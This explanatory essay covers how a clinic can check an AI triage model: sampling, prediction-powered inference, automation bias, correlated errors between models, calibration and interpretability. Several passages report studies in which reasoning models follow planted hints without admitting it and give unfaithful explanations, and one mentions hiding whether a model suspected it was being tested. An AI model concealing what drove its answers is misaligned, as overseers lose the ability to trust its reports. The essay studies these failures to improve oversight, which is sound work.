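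Discussing this case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who originally developed Isabelle, says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a kernel had let through. He compares the extra checker to a spare car, towed on a trailer, that breaks down along with the first. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used AI to find several more bugs in the kernel, and that nanoda caught them all. This partly answers Paulson, since it shows that two checkers do not always fail together. But people were looking for these bugs, so this is still not an example of a checker catching a false proof that someone had already believed.

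Lean has since added stronger protection. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that it will not accept contradictory mathematics. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche can check Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds. When Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

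Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so people still have to trust that kernel. Durán and Formanek could not say where such a chain of methods ends. In Lean's case it ends with the kernel, which many experts have read and which has had very few serious bugs over a long period. That is a reliabilist reason for trust, and a much better one than anybody has for trusting a language model directly, because the kernel is small enough to read and does only one job.

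### What reading the flagged messages leaves out

The clinic has no formal definition of "urgent", so only people can check the model's labels. If a nurse needs a minute to read each message, reading all 10,000 of a month's messages takes 167 hours. If the model flags 600, reading only those takes ten hours.

Suppose they find that 190 of the 600 are urgent. They know that 410 flags were false alarms, and they have dealt with 190 patients who needed help. They don't know how many of the other 9,400 messages are urgent, because they read none of them. The total of 190 would be the same whether the model had missed two urgent messages or 200.

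The staff could read a random 500 of the 9,400, which would take a little over eight hours. If none of the 500 is urgent, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the share of urgent messages in the pile. That is about 56 messages. The model may therefore have caught anywhere from 77% (190 of 246) to all of the urgent messages. If the nurses find one urgent message in the sample, the best estimate for the pile is about 19, and the upper limit rises to about 89.

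Sampling is a poor way to rule out a single missed message. If the pile contains exactly one, it is equally likely to be anywhere, so the clinic would have to read 95% of the pile, or 8,930 messages, to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is nearly as much work as reading everything.

The clinic can also combine samples from different months. If it reads 500 unflagged messages every month and finds nothing urgent for six months, the limit falls to about nine missed messages a month, as long as the model and the patients have not changed. The clinic can sample more heavily where it expects mistakes, such as among messages in Haitian Creole, and adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate.

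### Using a small sample to correct the model's count

Sometimes the clinic needs a total and not a decision about each message. To plan its staffing, it may want to know what share of all messages are urgent. The model flags 6.0% of them, which is obviously too high because so many flags are false alarms. Two nurses could label a random 500 of the month's 10,000 messages, including both flagged and unflagged ones. Suppose this is the result:

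| | Nurses say urgent | Nurses say not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Model does not flag | 1 | 471 | 472 |
| Total | 10 | 490 | 500 |

In the sample the model flags 5.6% and the nurses find 2.0%, so the model's figure is too high by 3.6 percentage points. The clinic subtracts that error from the model's figure for the whole month:

6.0% − (5.6% − 2.0%) = 2.4%

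This method is called prediction-powered inference. In general, if f(X) is the model's label for message X and Y is the nurses' label, both 1 for urgent and 0 for not urgent, the estimate is the average of f(X) over all N messages plus the average of Y − f(X) over the n messages in the sample:

(1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

*PERRY* (2025) explains that the model's labels reduce random error by covering many messages, while the nurses' labels remove the model's bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that the method gives valid margins of error without any assumptions about the model. This is attractive to the clinic because the guarantee comes from choosing the sample at random and labelling it correctly, both of which the clinic controls, and would hold even if the supplier had built the model badly.

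A valid margin of error can still be wide. In the example, the margin is about 1.8 points either way, and the uncertainty comes mainly from the 20 messages on which the model and the nurses disagree. If the clinic ignored the model and used only the nurses' 2.0%, the uncertainty would come from the ten urgent messages and the margin would be about 1.2 points, so using the model makes the estimate less precise.

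*PPI++* (2023) corrects this weakness by using only part of the adjustment, depending on how well the model predicts the human labels. Here the best share is about 0.3, so the estimate becomes 2.0% + 0.3 × (6.0% − 5.6%), or about 2.1%. Its margin is about 1.1 points, slightly smaller than the margin from the nurses' labels alone. A more accurate model would help much more. If it flagged about 2% of messages and disagreed with the nurses on only two of the 500, the original method would give a margin of about 0.6 points. The nurses would have to label nearly 2,000 messages to get that margin without the model.

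### False conclusions from labels nobody checked

Social scientists now use language models to label large collections of text, then use the labels to test hypotheses. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They used 18 models and several prompts to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published studies, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those based on human labels.

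The conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models tested and for half with the smallest. Wrong conclusions missed real differences more often than they reported false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied from 5% in detecting humour to more than 65% in classifying ideology, and careful wording of the prompt had almost no effect. By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a dishonest researcher could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed.

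The clinic could make the same kind of mistake without meaning to. Suppose 2% of daytime messages and 2% of night-time messages are urgent, but patients sound more worried at night, and the model is more likely to flag messages that sound worried. It flags 5.2% of 7,500 daytime messages and 8.4% of 2,500 night-time ones. By a standard statistical test, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million months. The clinic might then hire a night nurse it doesn't need. Collecting more messages would make the clinic surer of the wrong answer, because the test accounts only for random error and the model's error is systematic.

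Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone often protected against false positives better than 100,000 labels from a model. The false positive rate was about 10% with the human labels alone, and 30% to 40% when human and model labels were mixed without a correction. Statistical corrections similar to prediction-powered inference brought false positives down to the intended level, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was still about 20%, so part of the difficulty is that small samples miss real effects.

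The models in the study are older than those now available, and the more accurate ones were less likely to lead to a wrong conclusion. But the strongest predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close a result came to the threshold for statistical significance, which a better model does not change. A clinic that finds a large difference between day and night can confirm it with a few hundred hand-labelled messages. If the difference is small, the clinic should hesitate to act on the model's labels.

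### Reviewers who agree with the machine

All these checks assume that the nurses judge each answer independently, but a nurse who sees the model's label first may be influenced by it. Dratsch and colleagues tested this effect with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists rated breast X-rays on a standard scale after seeing a rating that the researchers attributed to an AI system. The suggested rating was correct in all ten practice cases but wrong in 12 of the 40 that followed. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

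Real systems are usually wrong less often than that, and a wrong rating on a scale doesn't always mean a missed cancer. But rarer errors could well be harder to catch, because reviewers have more reason to expect the machine to be right.

If a model labels about 98% of messages correctly and a nurse about 95%, the nurse will make fewer mistakes by always siding with the model. But then the nurse's signature adds nothing to the model's label, and the clinic is paying for a check it doesn't get. The clinic may also overestimate the model's accuracy, because every label the nurse copies counts as a confirmation.

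To keep nurses reading the random sample carefully, the clinic can hide the model's labels and mix flagged with unflagged messages. If nurses know that the model flagged none of the messages, they will expect to find nothing urgent and may start to skim. The clinic can also measure how carefully they read by adding old messages known to be urgent. Suppose it hides 50 of these among the 500 unflagged messages and the nurses find 40. They are catching about 80% of urgent messages, so if they find no other urgent messages, the upper limit on missed messages rises from 56 to about 70.

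Deference is harder to prevent in daily work, because flags are meant to attract attention. For the few highest-stakes decisions, the clinic could ask a nurse to write down a judgement before seeing the model's. This takes as long as working without a model, so it makes sense only where the clinic values a second opinion more than saving time.

### A second model as the checker

A second language model can read all 9,400 unflagged messages in about an hour, at little cost. But if the two models make the same mistakes, their agreement adds little evidence that the first is right, as with Goldman's experts who repeat one another.

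*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

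Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two models that both give the right answer to a wrongly marked question would count as sharing an error. Such mistakes could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, but probably not an agreement rate as high as 60% across all pairs.

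Kim and colleagues also studied what happens when one model grades another by comparing answers. Suppose the judge is right on 900 of 1,000 questions and the model it grades is right on 800. Both are right on 780 and both are wrong on 80. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 80, the judge will mark 48 mistakes as correct. It will also mark 20 correct answers as wrong, so the model will score 828 instead of 800. Now suppose the judge grades a better model that is right on 950 questions. Both are right on 880 and both are wrong on 30, and they give the same wrong answer on 18 of those. The judge marks those 18 mistakes as correct but marks 70 correct answers as wrong, so the model scores 898 instead of 950. The judge overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones, which is a problem for a clinic that wants to know whether a new model is better than its old one.

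Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. One of the works cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) has the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A standard formula shows how correlation can have such an effect. If n judges are equally reliable and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, their average is worth as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is 2. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.2.

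Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence in triage than on a multiple-choice test, because triage has only two labels. If both models are wrong about a message, they necessarily agree. Their disagreements are therefore much more useful to the clinic than their agreements. Suppose the second model flags 200 of the 9,400 messages that the first one passed, and the nurses read those 200 and find 12 urgent ones. Those 12 patients get help sooner, however similar the models are. But neither model flagged the other 9,200 messages. If the nurses read a random 500 of those and find nothing urgent, there could still be as many as 55 urgent messages among the 9,200.

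## Questioning the model

A nurse who disagrees with a colleague's label can ask for the reason, how sure the colleague is, and whether the answer would have changed if the patient's temperature had been higher. The clinic can ask a language model the same questions as often as it likes. If it has the model's weights, it can also examine the model's intermediate computations. These are all forms of interrogation, which means questioning a model about its answer, or varying the question, to learn what the answer depends on.

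Suppose a patient sends this message:

"I had my hernia repaired on Monday. The wound is red and warm, and I was shivering last night. My sister is a nurse and thinks it's nothing. Please also renew my blood pressure tablets."

A nurse would call it urgent, because redness and shivering a few days after surgery can mean an infection. The model answers "not urgent".

### Asking for reasons

When the clinic asks why, the model gives the plausible explanation that some redness is normal in the first week after an operation and that the patient reports no severe pain. But if removing the sentence about the sister would have changed the model's answer to "urgent", the explanation leaves out what determined the answer.

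An explanation is plausible if it convinces people. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines an explanation as faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model". People can also give plausible explanations that aren't faithful, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings.

Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they often plant an influence in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment in which researchers arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. When this pattern pointed to a wrong answer, models often chose that answer and argued for it in detail, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

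Newer "reasoning models" write a long chain of thought, or working, before they answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether this working discloses more. They asked models academic and professional questions from the MMLU benchmark, with and without a line such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". They kept the cases where the line made a model switch to D, and had another language model judge whether the working admitted the professor's influence rather than merely repeating the line.

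The working from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cited the influence in 59% of those cases, compared with 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart. For two other reasoning models, the figures were 47% and 68%. Rates were lower for less obvious cues. When a black square marked the suggested option, the working from the three reasoning models cited its influence between 17% and 35% of the time. When any of the models changed its answer after a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", its working almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason.

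That last result means a nurse's doubt about a label may itself change the model's answer, and the model will then probably give a medical reason for the change. It is safer to send the message again in a new session, without hinting at what the nurse thinks.

Chua and Evans suspect that training explains part of the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Developers have commonly trained non-reasoning models with a reward model, which scores a whole response by how much people would like it, whereas DeepSeek-R1's developers rewarded it mostly for correct final answers. When the researchers had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, it gave higher scores to the ones that hid the cue. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the developers' own reward models.

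*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. They most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as an answer key obtained without permission (79%), and less often acknowledged a professor's opinion (54%). The sister's opinion is closer to the professor's opinion than to a hint that involves breaking rules. The rates also depend on how the responses are classified, since a second method gave 83% overall for the same responses.

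A rough keyword count in the same study found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, not to list what had influenced them. Either way, a clinic that sees only the final answer will miss much of the information in the working.

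The most recent follow-up, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), tested eleven models in October. All eleven sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them. Hints that took some working out had little unmentioned influence, probably because a model that needs written steps to use a hint can't easily leave the hint out of them. Qwen3.5-122B was the one clear exception. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence for a dosage calculation than for a triage label, because a model can defer to the opinion of a patient's sister without calculating anything.

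Documents that the clinic's software adds to the input, such as the patient's record, can also influence the model's answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's views on matters such as politics and ethics, either in the user's message or, in identical words, through a software tool. Every model stated less often that it was tailoring its answer when the information came from the tool. The same was true when the models had to infer the user's views from raw emails or notes.

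Telling the models to name their sources and say how each had shaped the answer didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between the two routes in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models left more of the influence of the user's own message unstated. The study didn't cover medical records, but the clinic should at least test whether an old note saying "worries a lot" lowers a patient's priority without appearing in the explanation.

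Some omissions are easier to fix. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) looked at how models explain a refusal that several rules each justify. Two small models, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave two or more reasons in only 34% and 20% of their explanations. When the prompt asked for every rule, the figures rose to 71% and 75%. The clinic should therefore ask for all the reasons, not just "the reason".

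Stated reasons also carry some real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this by asking whether a model's explanation helps someone predict its next answer. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer about a similar patient, perhaps one who differs only in age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the predictor's accuracy, the score is

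(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

The score is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 80% to 85% gives a score of 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%, but between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 answered that a car should drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it answered that the car should swerve.

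### Asking how sure the model is

A model's confidence would be useful even without a reason, if low confidence reliably marked the doubtful cases. The clinic can ask the model for the probability that a message is urgent and check whether the model is calibrated. It is calibrated if about 10% of the messages it gives a 10% probability turn out to be urgent, and likewise for every other probability.

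Suppose a month's silent trial gives these results:

| Model's stated chance that the message is urgent | Messages | Urgent according to nurses | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| 50% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 90% | 200 | 111 | 55.5% |

The model's probabilities imply 470 urgent messages, but there were 200. A common summary of calibration is the average gap between the stated and actual figures, weighted by the number of messages:

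(9,000 × 0.9 + 500 × 6 + 300 × 30 + 200 × 34.5) / 10,000 = 2.7 percentage points

This looks small because most messages are obviously routine. The gap is 30 points or more for the 500 messages with the highest scores.

The clinic can still use the scores if it replaces each one with the measured share of messages with that score that were urgent. If it used the stated scores, it would flag the 10% group, which is above its cut-off of 4.8%. But only 4% of that group is urgent, so flagging it would cause 480 false alarms to avoid 20 misses, which the clinic counts as equal to 400 false alarms. The correction holds only while the model and the mix of messages stay the same. The clinic also has to measure the shares in an ordinary month, because its test set contains far too many urgent messages.

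Good calibration is not enough. A model that gave every message a 2% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A model can also be calibrated overall but overconfident about messages in Haitian Creole, so the clinic should make a separate table for any group it worries about.

Young cites research by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Many users, though, never ask a model for a numerical estimate of its confidence and rely on whether its answer sounds doubtful. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often 18 recent models hedged when they got easy questions wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second judge put the figures at 26%, 10% and 6%. By either judge's figures,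 most wrong answers from each company came without a warning.

The researchers didn't record hedging in correct answers, so these figures can't show whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, gets 70 wrong, and hedges on 27 of those. If it also hedges on 363 of its 930 correct answers, 7% of its hedged answers are wrong, the same as its overall error rate. If it hedges on only 37 correct answers, 42% of its hedged answers are wrong, and a nurse should read every one. A clinic can find out which case is closer to its own by counting hedges in both the correct and the wrong answers across its whole test set.

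Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Results from Kelly and colleagues suggest that this works better for weak models than for strong ones. In four tries at each question, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on about 31% of questions and only wrong answers on about 16%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest, gave a mixture on about 0.4% and only wrong answers on about 2%. It repeated almost all its mistakes, so a user who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have missed them.

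### Changing the question

Repeating a question exactly can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, but changing the question sometimes can. The clinic can take the message about the hernia, change one thing at a time, and send each version ten times. The results might look like this:

| Version | Correct label | Times the model answers "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Urgent | 2 of 10 |
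| Reworded: "The cut has gone pink and hot, and I had the shakes" | Urgent | 3 of 10 |
| Reordered: request for tablets comes first | Urgent | 1 of 10 |
| Sister is a teacher, not a nurse | Urgent | 9 of 10 |
| No mention of the sister | Urgent | 10 of 10 |
| Wound is dry and closing, no shivering | Not urgent | 0 of 10 |

Rewording and reordering the message make little difference to the answer. The model responds correctly when the symptoms go away, so it is using them. But it gives far too much weight to the patient's report of a nurse's opinion, which was missing from its explanation. Replacing "nurse" with "teacher" is a useful test because it changes only one word, whereas deleting the whole sentence also shortens the message, which alone could have affected the answer.

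One message can't show whether this is a general weakness. The clinic could add the same sentence to 50 other urgent messages. If eight labels change from "urgent" to "not urgent" and none change the other way, the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.008. The clinic could then tell the model in the prompt to disregard relatives' opinions and run the test again. It doesn't need to relabel the messages, because the added sentence doesn't change how urgent they are.

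Kelly and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that require the same skill but change the names, the order or the visual details. Typical tasks are counting the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming, or following an instruction that forbids certain words. The researchers asked every question six times.

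They then estimated the chance that a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of its four questions. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

[c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3)] / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

Six correct answers earn a score of 1, and five earn 1/3. The family's score is the product of its four results, so a model that is correct on 23 of the 24 attempts scores only 1/3 for that family.

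The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average score for whole families was 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. Some drop is inevitable because all 16 answers in a family have to be right. If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time, independently of its other answers, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models did much better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions.

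The questions that a model got wrong were rarely in the same family. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake, the model made mistakes on just one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. This suggests that the models usually had the necessary skill and failed on some detail of one version. For the clinic, three correct answers about wound infections therefore don't guarantee a fourth, and testing a few variants of a message can expose a failure that the original doesn't.

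These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary work. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On questions that used only text, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% for whole families. Individual volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had dropped the ones people found hardest. The best models beat that on single tries, but nobody tested people on whole families.

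In about 8% of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. This type of error is especially relevant to triage because a model that has processed thousands of routine requests for blood pressure tablets could miss an unusual last line in the same way. The clinic can test for this by adding a dangerous symptom to the end of otherwise routine messages.

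Researchers can also work backwards from a mistake to its cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model investigates another. The investigating model finds odd behaviour, proposes causes, and edits the prompt to test each one. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, had to explain a piece of code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The investigating model traced the mistake to the misleading names by changing "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't affect what the code does. The error then appeared in only one of 30 responses. A full investigation cost $1 to $2.

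Mayne and colleagues also think a model knows more about itself than an outsider does, because a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. The studies used different models and tasks, so both results may be right. The clinic doesn't have to settle the question, because it can send the edited message and see how the model responds.

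A model can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it answers "not urgent" to every version of an urgent message. The clinic can detect this only if it knows the correct label or includes a version whose label should change.

### Looking inside the model

With an open-weight model, the clinic could also examine the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Interpretability tools try to turn these numbers into a form people can understand. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features with short labels, such as "surgery" or "reassurance". A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations, and an activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about them.

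Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these three tools help explain ordinary behaviour. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what that model did. In some trials Claude had only the conversation, and in others it could also use one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

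The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly described that part of the prompt as causing the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. For the hernia message, such a tool might report that the model had represented "nurse", "reassurance" and "not urgent", which anyone could guess from the message and the answer.

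The same kinds of tools have worked well on models that researchers fine-tuned to hide something, such as a secret word. The hidden word stands out because it shows up in the activations but nowhere in the prompt. A clinic that downloads a fine-tuned model from an unfamiliar source may therefore learn more from these tools than one that wants to know why a standard model misjudged a message.

In the study, the tools could only read activations. Changing activations can establish more, as in the preeclampsia experiment, but doing so requires specialists and access to the weights. For most triage errors, the clinic would learn as much by deleting a sentence from the message.

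Interpretability tools are most valuable for questions that editing the prompt can't answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic has used them for this purpose in its reports on new models. Nobody can independently check the answers to such questions, and the tools' poor results in cases that researchers could check are a reason for caution.

### Explanations that fit the model but not the world

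Suppose a perfect explanation tool showed that the model gives higher scores to messages sent at three in the morning. The explanation would be faithful, and the model might be reliable, since people who write at that hour are often ill. But a manager who read the explanation as a medical finding would be mistaken, because writing at night doesn't make anyone ill. If the clinic took on many patients who work night shifts, the pattern could stop being useful.

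*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* uses two imaginary models to make the same point. People judge reliability by comparing a model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison provides evidence about what produces the outcomes in the world, so making the model more accurate or the explanation more exact doesn't supply that evidence.

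That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. A faithful explanation can still suggest what to investigate, as in the knot research. The clinic may rely on a well-tested label without treating the reason behind it as medical knowledge.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) gives an example of a model that often acted successfully but explained its actions wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5 had to speed up computer programs by choosing among 12 changes to how the computer executes them. In each round, it saw performance measurements, proposed a cause for the slowness, and picked a change. The changes helped 72% of the time, but the measurements supported the proposed explanation only 41% of the time. In one case, the model attributed the slowness to cache misses, which happen when a processor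 has to fetch data from slower memory. Its changes made the program up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed.

A second task gave the opposite result. The model had to improve the training of a small image classifier, and here it had direct evidence of whether training was going badly. The measurements supported 90% of its explanations, but only 60% of its changes helped. In one round it correctly identified that training had become unstable, but its remedy failed, and the classifier's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

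With only two tasks, the study can't show how common either pattern is. Its test of explanations is also imperfect, because a measurement can change as predicted by chance alone, or miss a real effect. Chacón Sartori estimates that these errors could shift the percentages by 10 to 15 points, which is too little to explain the reversal. However, the two tasks differ in many ways, so it isn't clear that seeing the causes more directly made the difference.

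In triage, the equivalent of the second task would be a model that correctly identifies a possible wound infection but then advises the patient to wait until Friday, so a nurse who checked only the diagnosis would miss the bad advice.

### Using explanations that may be unfaithful

A nurse can check the facts in an explanation, such as the date of an operation, even if those facts did not affect the model's answer. The clinic can make checking easier by asking for claims that a person or program can test. For example, the prompt could require the model to quote the words in the message that support its label and list every symptom it found. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the message. If the list for the hernia message includes redness but not shivering, the nurse can immediately see the omission. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for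 explanations can lower a model's accuracy. The explanations can also differ between identical runs. The clinic should therefore test the longer prompt as if it were a new one, or get the label first and ask for the quotations in a separate request.

Varying the questions can also help nurses decide which messages to read. The clinic's software could send the model each of the month's 9,400 unflagged messages a second time, with the sentences in a different order. If 150 labels change, a nurse can read those messages in two and a half hours. The share of urgent messages may well be higher than in a random selection, though the clinic would have to confirm this by counting. Nurses would still need to read a random sample of the other 9,250.
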